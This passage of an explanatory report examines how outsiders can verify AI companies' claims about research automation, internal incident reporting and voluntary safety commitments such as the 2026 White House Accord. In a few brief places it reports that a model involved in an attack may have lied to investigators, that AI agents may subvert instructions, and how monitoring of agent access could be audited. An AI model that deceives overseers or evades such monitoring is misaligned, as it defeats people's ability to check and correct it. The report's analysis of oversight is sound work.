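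The outside investigation also had weaknesses. The investigators had too much material to read, so they gave much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. It made mistakes that they didn't notice for some time, and they couldn't rule out that it had lied. They also admitted that they made some drafting and redaction decisions partly to avoid discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future. They stood by their conclusions, but an investigator with a legal right to enter wouldn't have the same incentive.

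### How much of Anthropic's research does Claude lead?

Companies also rely on their own models to measure progress. In September 2026, Anthropic published an index of how far it has automated its AI research and development. The index grades work by how large a part Claude plays in it. Anthropic reported that the share of work Claude "leads" under human supervision rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August, and noted that its own models had made the ratings.

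A constant rating error is unlikely to explain such a large rise. If the rater wrongly credited Claude with leading the same share of ordinary work in both months, that share could be no larger than February's figure, which was under 1%, so it would explain less than one percentage point of August's figure. But this assumes that the rater applied the same standard in both months. A newer rating model might give higher ratings for the same work, or Claude's notes on its work might have become more persuasive without Claude doing more of it. Anthropic could test this by having one model, and some people, rate work from both months without knowing which month it came from.

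Even with perfect ratings, the index could be misleading, depending on what it counts. Suppose people lead 1,000 tasks in February and Claude leads almost none. By August, people still lead 1,000, but Claude has become so cheap to use that it leads 350 small experiments that nobody would have run before. Claude now leads 26% of tasks (350 of 1,350), although it hasn't taken over any work from people. If its experiments take a quarter as long as the other tasks, its share of the total time is only about 8%.

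Outsiders can't tell how far this describes Anthropic, because the tasks and their individual ratings are internal. METR's embedded evaluators could check by rating a random sample. With 200 tasks, their estimate of Claude's share would usually fall within about 6 percentage points of the true figure, close enough to distinguish 26% from 1%. They would also need to confirm that Anthropic's list of tasks was complete.

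Staff in METR's study said that AI was mainly assisting researchers. This is compatible with the index, since Claude could lead a quarter of the tasks and assist with most of the rest. METR also found that progress had roughly doubled, but that doesn't confirm the index's 26% figure, because AI can speed up research without leading any of it.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) argues that no single measure is enough and proposes 14 that can compensate for each other's weaknesses. Several would help test Anthropic's claim. If Claude leads much more of the work, we would expect researchers to spend their time differently, a larger share of research spending to go to computing relative to staff, and Claude to be allowed to do more without approval. Chan and colleagues also suggest tracking how often AI agents subvert their instructions and how many AI mistakes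 human reviewers miss. A rise in automation would be much more worrying if these rose too. They accept that companies may need to share some figures only with auditors or governments.

### OpenAI's research intern

On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced that by its own measurements it had built an automated research intern. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, September 2026) defines this as a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct it and set the priorities. Altman had said in October 2025 that OpenAI aimed to have one by September 2026, so the company set the goal, defined it and judged that it had met it on time.

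*OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (Help Net Security, September 2026) reports that people had to intervene in over half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours, which makes the milestone look less clear-cut. This doesn't make the claim false, because a human intern needs help too. Correcting one line of code and rescuing the system from a hopeless approach both count as interventions, but only the second would suggest that the system can't do the job.

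Neither company's figure can be converted into the other's, because OpenAI claims that a system can do a certain kind of task, whereas Anthropic claims that Claude did a certain share of the work. A company could have a capable AI research intern and use it for 5% of its research, or have AI lead 26% of its research but only in tasks that take an hour. Outsiders could more easily test OpenAI's claim, by giving the system research problems whose results they knew but had not published, than Anthropic's, which can be checked only against Anthropic's records.

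Both companies also have mixed motives. A high figure helps a company impress investors and recruits, and it supports the argument both chief executives were making that month for slowing the industry down. A company that wanted to avoid triggering its own safeguards would benefit from a low figure.

### Reporting problems inside the company

A company can disclose a problem only if the people who notice it tell someone with the authority to act. At OpenAI, one team had seen the message board in May, but the leaders who handled the July alert didn't know that it existed or why it mattered, though nobody had necessarily hidden it from them. OpenAI has since promised clearer rules on when to escalate a concern and who can stop or restart a run. For the most severe alerts, responders must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. This is much better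 than leaving the decision to whoever is on call, and the alert logs would show whether staff followed the rule.

Anthropic has a procedure for staff to report possible breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Under version 2.2 of the policy, staff could report anonymously to the responsible scaling officer, or take a report to the board if it concerned the officer's own conduct. Anthropic promised to protect them from retaliation, investigate each report, take corrective action if the report was well founded, and keep a record. The officer would regularly tell the board about substantial cases and overall trends.

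Anthropic's reporting procedure has some force, but management makes most of the important decisions. It judges whether a report is well founded, what correction is proportionate and which cases are substantial enough for the board. The procedure doesn't require Anthropic to tell the public about a breach or let an outsider see the record. An employee who believed that the August risk report understated how fast AI was accelerating research would report this to the responsible scaling officer. The officer might handle the complaint fairly, but would be reviewing a judgement that their own company had already published.

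Vague wording makes the problem worse, because staff can report a breach only if they can tell that one has happened. Anthropic disclosed in 2024 that it had finished an evaluation three days late, and an employee could easily show a breach like that. Showing that the company failed to "strongly consider" a pause would be much harder.

Anthropic has sometimes disclosed serious lapses that outsiders could hardly have found. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes one from Anthropic's August risk report. From May 2025 until April 2026, the classifiers meant to stop models from helping anyone build a biological weapon did not cover these contractor chats. Testers using the public product would have found the filters working normally. Anthropic disclosed the lapse about four months after it ended, and most press coverage of the report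 focused on other matters.

The disclosure is good evidence that Anthropic doesn't hide all its serious lapses. But without the internal record, outsiders can't tell whether this lapse was one of two serious ones that year or one of twenty. Anthropic could publish how many non-compliance reports it receives each year, how many it found justified and how many reached the board. An embedded evaluator could then check those totals against the internal record without identifying anyone who made a report.

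## Which safety commitments can be checked, and have companies kept them?

A verifiable commitment is a promise specific enough that a named outsider could determine whether the company kept it. Frontier AI companies have made many public safety promises since 2023, several at the request of governments, but few are that specific. Researchers have still tried to score companies on these promises, and critics have accused OpenAI, Google and xAI of breaking particular ones.

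### The parts of a verifiable commitment

Suppose a company promises to let outsiders test the security of its model weights. To hold the company to that promise, an outsider would need to know:

- who acts, which might be the company alone or also the cloud provider that stores the weights
- what they do, such as hiring a security firm to try to steal the weights
- what triggers the action, such as finishing a new frontier model
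- the deadline, such as 30 days after the trigger
- what evidence the action produces, such as a report on which attacks worked
- who checks that evidence
- what follows a breach, such as a delay to the model's release
- how the company may change the promise, such as only after 90 days' public notice

Without a rule for changes, a company that is about to break a promise can rewrite it first. A promise can still be useful without all eight parts. A deadline and a visible action are enough to show whether the company kept it, even if breaking it has no consequences.

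### Promises from 2023 to 2026

Seven companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House in July 2023. Eight more companies joined in September 2023, and Apple in July 2024. They promised to test their models for dangers, share information about risks, protect model weights, reward outsiders who report flaws, mark AI-generated audio and images, publish reports on their models, research the risks to society, and work on problems such as climate change and cancer.

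The July version covered only models more powerful overall than "the current industry frontier". If that frontier moves over time, a company that always trails the leader would never have a model covered. The September version covered models more powerful than the company's own best model, which is easier to apply, although neither version specified how to measure power.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. Each company promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework had to set thresholds for intolerable risk, and the company promised not to develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the risk below them. Because the companies set these thresholds themselves, outsiders would struggle to show that one had broken its commitment. This is true even of Anthropic,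 which signed in Seoul and later dropped the promise to pause from its own policy.

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence.

| | White House, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | Accord, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who acts | Each signatory | Each signatory | Each signatory |
| What they do | Eight broad commitments | Publish a safety framework and follow it | Set up four layers of controls and audits |
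| Trigger | A model more powerful than earlier ones | A risk that reaches the company's own threshold | Training and deploying frontier models |
| Deadline | None, though companies promised to start immediately | The Paris summit, for the framework | None at signing; dates added in December |
| Evidence | Public reports on new models | The framework, and public information about how the company applies it | Reports to a committee of the company's board |
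| Who checks | Nobody named | Nobody named | An auditor or evaluator that the company chooses |
| What follows a breach | Nothing stated | Nothing stated | Nothing stated |
| How it may change | Lapses when regulation covers the same issues | No procedure stated | Companies meet regularly to set standards |

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published two weeks before the Accord, Amodei proposed three steps. AI companies would admit embedded evaluators, the industry would coordinate how fast it advances, and countries would cooperate globally. Anthropic committed to admitting evaluators without waiting for other companies, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same.

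Outsiders can easily check the first step, because an evaluator can say whether the company let it in. METR's staff moved into Anthropic a month later. The other two steps depend on coordination, so no company can break them alone, and each can blame the others if coordination fails. Amodei could make the second step checkable by naming the companies whose agreement would be enough, the slowdown Anthropic would then accept, and a date.

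### What the Accord asks for

Trump called the Accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The Accord's four layers are internal controls on models, an internal team that makes sure the controls work, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives their reports. The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* describes these as mandates, but the signatories wrote only that they "believe" each company "should" implement them.

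Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* compares this wording with the agreements that CFIUS, the US committee that reviews foreign investment, negotiates with companies. By law, those agreements must be effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable. Its author, who worked on them, writes that any government lawyer would strike out "believe" and "should", because nobody could show that a company had broken a promise worded that way. The signatories use firmer wording in the Accord's closing sentence, which says their companies "are committed to doing this".

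Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the Accord doesn't establish a common auditor or testing method. The Accord also states no penalty. The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026) reports that Representative Ro Khanna wants the auditors to report to a federal agency, which would at least show their findings to someone the company doesn't employ.

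Even careful readers disagree about what the companies promised. Sanger (2026) writes in *Trump's AI safety pact revives Biden-era model* that they committed to embedding outside experts who could blow the whistle, but none of the four clauses contains that promise. He may have been thinking of the pledges Anthropic and OpenAI made earlier in the month.

On 3 December, the White House and the six companies agreed on dates for several steps, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a process for putting the controls in place. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum standards for those controls. The companies "will aim" to have a board committee review their compliance by the same date.

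These dates are an improvement because anyone can ask the six companies on 1 January who their auditors are, and a company with no answer will have missed a deadline. But the announced terms don't require the auditors to publish their findings. The companies will also write the minimum standards themselves, so a company could meet every deadline with controls that do little.

A federal group could follow up. On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" of senior officials. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) says it will coordinate federal policy and report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, by about the start of February. The Force could ask for the auditors' reports and say how many companies supplied them, though its role as described is to coordinate policy and report, not to inspect companies.

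### One clause, rewritten

In the third layer, companies should "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess whether their controls are "operating as intended". The company decides what it intends. If it built monitoring that catches half of all attacks and intended nothing better, an auditor could truthfully report that the monitoring was operating as intended. A version that outsiders could check might read:

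> By 31 March 2027, and every six months after, the company will let an outside auditor test whether its monitoring stops AI agents from entering systems they have no permission to use. The auditor must earn less than 5% of its income from the company. It will stage 300 attacks that the company has not seen, covering training, evaluation and internal use. If the monitoring stops fewer than 285, the company will switch off tool use for its most capable models within 24 hours and keep it off until the monitoring passes a new test. The auditor will publish the result within 30 days, and the company may remove only details that would help an attacker. If the company misses a deadline or leaves tool use on after a failure, the auditor will announce the breach within five days and the company will pay $20 million a day into a fund for independent testing. The company may loosen this clause only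 after 90 days' public notice, and after a failed test it may not do so until the monitoring passes a new one.

If the company signed this, it would give up the right to decide whether its own monitoring is good enough. It would also need a margin of safety. If the attacks are independent, monitoring that stops 95% of them on average would fail the test by chance about 43% of the time. Monitoring that stops 97% would pass about 98% of the time, and monitoring that stops 90% would almost never pass.

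Companies increasingly use AI agents for research, so switching off the agents' tools after a failure would stop much of that work. OpenAI's pause in September, which covered similar activities, lasted 11 days. A company that failed would also lose control over whether and how the bad news came out, while rivals that hadn't signed could say nothing and look safer.

A company that adopted the rewritten clause would also take on more legal risk. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, argues for flexible, voluntary promises partly because the Federal Trade Commission could punish companies that break the promises they make publicly. The rewritten clause would make that far easier, because the agency could compare the company's conduct with a number and a date. This helps explain why a company's lawyers might prefer the original.

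The rewritten clause still has weaknesses. The auditor might write easy attacks, or the company might train its monitoring on the kinds of attack earlier auditors used. A more capable model might also try something unlike any of the 300 attacks. Passing would show that the monitoring had stopped a particular set of attacks, not that the company's agents are safe.

### How researchers scored the 2023 promises

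*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed study of the 2023 commitments. It splits the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has a programme for detecting insider threats. A company scored 1 on an indicator if its own public documents showed that it met that part of the promise, and 0 otherwise. The researchers ignored leaks and press reports, and counted only what they had found by 31 December 2024.

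Two researchers independently scored all 16 companies on all 30 indicators. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores (about 76%), and the whole team settled the rest. Many disagreements came from the wording of the commitments. For example, companies promised to "advance" privacy without specifying how much privacy research would be enough.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of the 30 indicators (83%), followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Apple scored lowest, with 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74%, and the other ten companies averaged 41%. Membership may help companies keep their promises, but the Forum's members also have the most staff working on frontier safety.

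Some high scores are weak evidence that companies kept their commitments. The highest average, 92%, was for marking AI-generated audio and images, but only eight of the 16 companies make models that produce either, and most of the others got full marks because they had nothing to mark. Every company also got the point for joining a forum for sharing information, because all 16 belonged to a consortium run by the US government. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they had arrangements to share non-public information with the government itself.

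The researchers generally gave companies the benefit of the doubt. For example, Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting some child abuse. A score of 1 therefore means that a company did something to fulfil the promise, not necessarily that it did so well.

Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, averaging 17%. Eleven of the 16 scored zero, and none received full marks. Only Anthropic mentioned an insider-risk programme in its documents. Companies also scored poorly on rewarding outsiders who report flaws, averaging 34%. That result is more surprising because companies have little reason to keep a reward secret, since it can't attract reports unless people know about it.

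The study couldn't show whether the promises changed what companies did. For instance, all 16 companies reported their models' capabilities, but a company selling a model would do that anyway. To measure the effect of a promise, researchers would need to know what each company was doing before it signed.

### Scores for safety practices and frameworks

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, publishes the AI Safety Index. For the December 2025 edition, eight outside experts graded eight companies on 35 indicators in six areas, such as risk assessment, safety frameworks and information sharing. The experts used public information and the companies' survey answers. Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and the other five companies a D or D−. No company scored above a D for its plans to control AI that exceeds human abilities.

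In the Index, experts grade how good companies' practices are, so a company could keep every promise it had made and still get a D. The Institute's campaigning is a reason to read the grades with some care, although the experts, not the Institute, assigned them. It is reassuring that the Index's top three companies also came top in Wang and colleagues' study, which used a different method.

*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks published by 12 of the 20 companies that had signed the Seoul promises. It used 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored only 52%. Almost none of the frameworks gave a number for how much risk the company would tolerate or specified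 the capabilities at which it would pause development.

Most signatories kept the part of the Seoul promise that had a deadline and a visible result, but did much worse on the part about thresholds. The low scores don't prove that companies broke the promise, because the Seoul text didn't require them to meet nuclear industry standards.

### What a low score can't show

All these studies score what companies disclose, so a company that guards its weights well but doesn't say so gets the same zero as one that leaves them unprotected. All 16 companies could have excellent weight security and still average 17% for it if most had said nothing about it. Companies have a good reason for some of this silence, since a detailed account of their defences would help thieves. They had also never agreed to make the evidence public, except by promising to publish reports on their models.

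A study that relies on a company's documents can make the opposite mistake and give the company a point for describing a programme that barely exists. A company could also raise its score by publishing more about what it already does, without making anything safer.

Asking companies directly helps a little. In 2024, MIT Technology Review asked the seven original signatories how they had met each commitment, and six answered, according to Wang and colleagues. But these answers were still the companies' own accounts.

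Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report what they did to meet a commitment, for example six months after making it. Anthropic does something similar on its Transparency Hub, where it lists its safety practices and the voluntary commitments each one relates to. It also archives earlier versions, so outsiders can compare them. In both the August 2025 and July 2026 versions, Anthropic says it "may employ" the risk assessment methods it lists. Readers can't tell from this wording which methods it used on a particular model, or whether it missed any commitment.

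An auditor could solve much of the problem by answering Wang and colleagues' 30 questions from internal evidence and publishing only "yes" or "no" for each. The public would then learn whether a company has a programme for detecting insider threats without learning how to evade it.

### OpenAI's 20% of computing power

In July 2023, OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment to work out how to control AI much smarter than people. It promised to dedicate 20% of the computing power it had already secured to this problem over the next four years. In May 2024, the team's co-leader Jan Leike resigned and wrote that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI dissolved the team that month. Fortune then reported, citing people familiar with the team, that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for computing power and had never come close to giving it 20%.

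Altman responded to Leike's criticism by agreeing that OpenAI had "a lot more to do". When US senators asked about the pledge that summer, OpenAI replied that it had committed at least 20% of its computing resources to safety, and that it had always meant this to cover safety work across the company rather than a single team.

The later version of the promise could commit OpenAI to far more computing power for safety than the original. Suppose OpenAI had secured 100 units of computing power by July 2023. The original pledge would be for 20 units over four years, or about 5 a year. If OpenAI later used 1,000 units a year, those 5 units would be 0.5% of its computing, while the later version, 20% of all its computing, would require 200 units. But the later version would also be easier to satisfy, because "safety" could include work that OpenAI needs for its products anyway, such as teaching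 a chatbot to refuse dangerous requests.

OpenAI's explanation doesn't fit its original announcement well, because the announcement introduced a particular team and a particular problem. Still, nobody outside the company can be certain that OpenAI broke the promise. The four years don't end until July 2027, and OpenAI never published how much computing power it had secured, how it would spread the 20% over the period or what would count as alignment research. Leike's statement and Fortune's sources are good evidence that the team was short of computing power in its first year, but they don't show what other teams received. OpenAI could settle the matter by giving an auditor the July 2023 total and a log of the computing power used for alignment research since then.

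### Google's late model card

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025, labelled experimental, and soon let anyone use it for free. It published a model card, a short version of a system card, on 16 April. In 2023 Google had promised the White House that it would publish a report with its safety evaluations for every significant new public release. Critics said the card was late and contained too little about the tests. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking its Seoul commitments.

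Google answered in April that the release was experimental and that it would publish a model card when the model became generally available. It said it had already tested the model for safety. In response to the letter, it said it was honouring its commitments and that outside testers, including the UK AI Security Institute, had examined the model.

The disagreement is mostly about what counts as a release. The card came 22 days after the experimental version was released on 25 March, but two months before the model became generally available on 17 June. The critics have the better argument, because the card is meant to tell people about a model's risks while they are using it, and labelling the model "experimental" doesn't reduce those risks. But the 2023 promise had no deadline, so Google could publish three weeks late without clearly breaking it. California's SB 53 now requires a report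 by the day a company deploys a new frontier model, which removes most of this ambiguity.

### xAI's missed date

On 10 February 2025, as the Paris summit opened, xAI published an eight-page draft safety framework that applied only to future models not yet in development. xAI wrote that it would publish an updated version within three months, by 10 May. The Midas Project pointed out that the date had passed with no new version, and xAI did not publicly explain the delay. It released Grok 4, its most capable model, in July and published the finished framework on 20 August, 102 days late.

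This is the clearest breach of the three and the easiest to establish, because anyone could confirm it by checking the date and looking online. Whether xAI also broke its Seoul promise is less certain. The company published a draft by the summit, but the draft covered none of its existing models, so it hardly fulfils the purpose of that promise.

The date showed only that the framework was late, not whether it was any good. One condition for releasing a model under the finished version is that the model lies in fewer than half of its answers on MASK, a test of whether models say things that contradict what they believe. Outsiders can check that condition precisely, but a model that lied in 49% of its answers would meet it.

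### Should companies make precise promises?

xAI's MASK threshold supports the argument that precise promises invite gaming. A company that expects people to hold it to a number will choose one it can easily meet, or tune its models to the test. A company that abandons a precise promise also looks worse than a rival that never made one, which encourages vagueness just as SB 53's fines may.

Vague promises have an advantage while nobody knows which safeguards work best. Wang and colleagues criticise the 2023 wording but accept that voluntary measures let companies try different approaches and think about more than legal risk.

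Precise promises are useful even when they fail, because outsiders can see the failure. Critics of such promises underestimate this. Outsiders know that Anthropic dropped its promise to pause because the original wording was specific enough to show the change. They can argue that xAI's threshold is too weak because xAI published the number. If both companies had promised only to "manage risks responsibly", they could have behaved just as they did, and nobody could have shown that anything had changed.

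The limited record also suggests that precision works better for some promises than others. Companies control dates, publications, spending and who gets access, so they can make exact promises about these if they define their terms better than OpenAI did in its 20% compute pledge. As Cotra objects, there is no settled test for control over a model, so an exact target would mostly encourage companies to improve the number rather than their control. For such goals, a company could promise precisely how it will decide, including who reviews the decision and what the reviewers may publish, and leave the choice of tests open.

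Ben Buchanan, who helped write the 2023 commitments and has since consulted for Anthropic, told Sanger that the Biden administration knew at the time that voluntary pledges wouldn't be enough. Biden then issued an executive order, which Trump later revoked. The Accord's signatories also accept that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". A law that only copied the Accord's wording would still let each company decide what its controls are intended to do.
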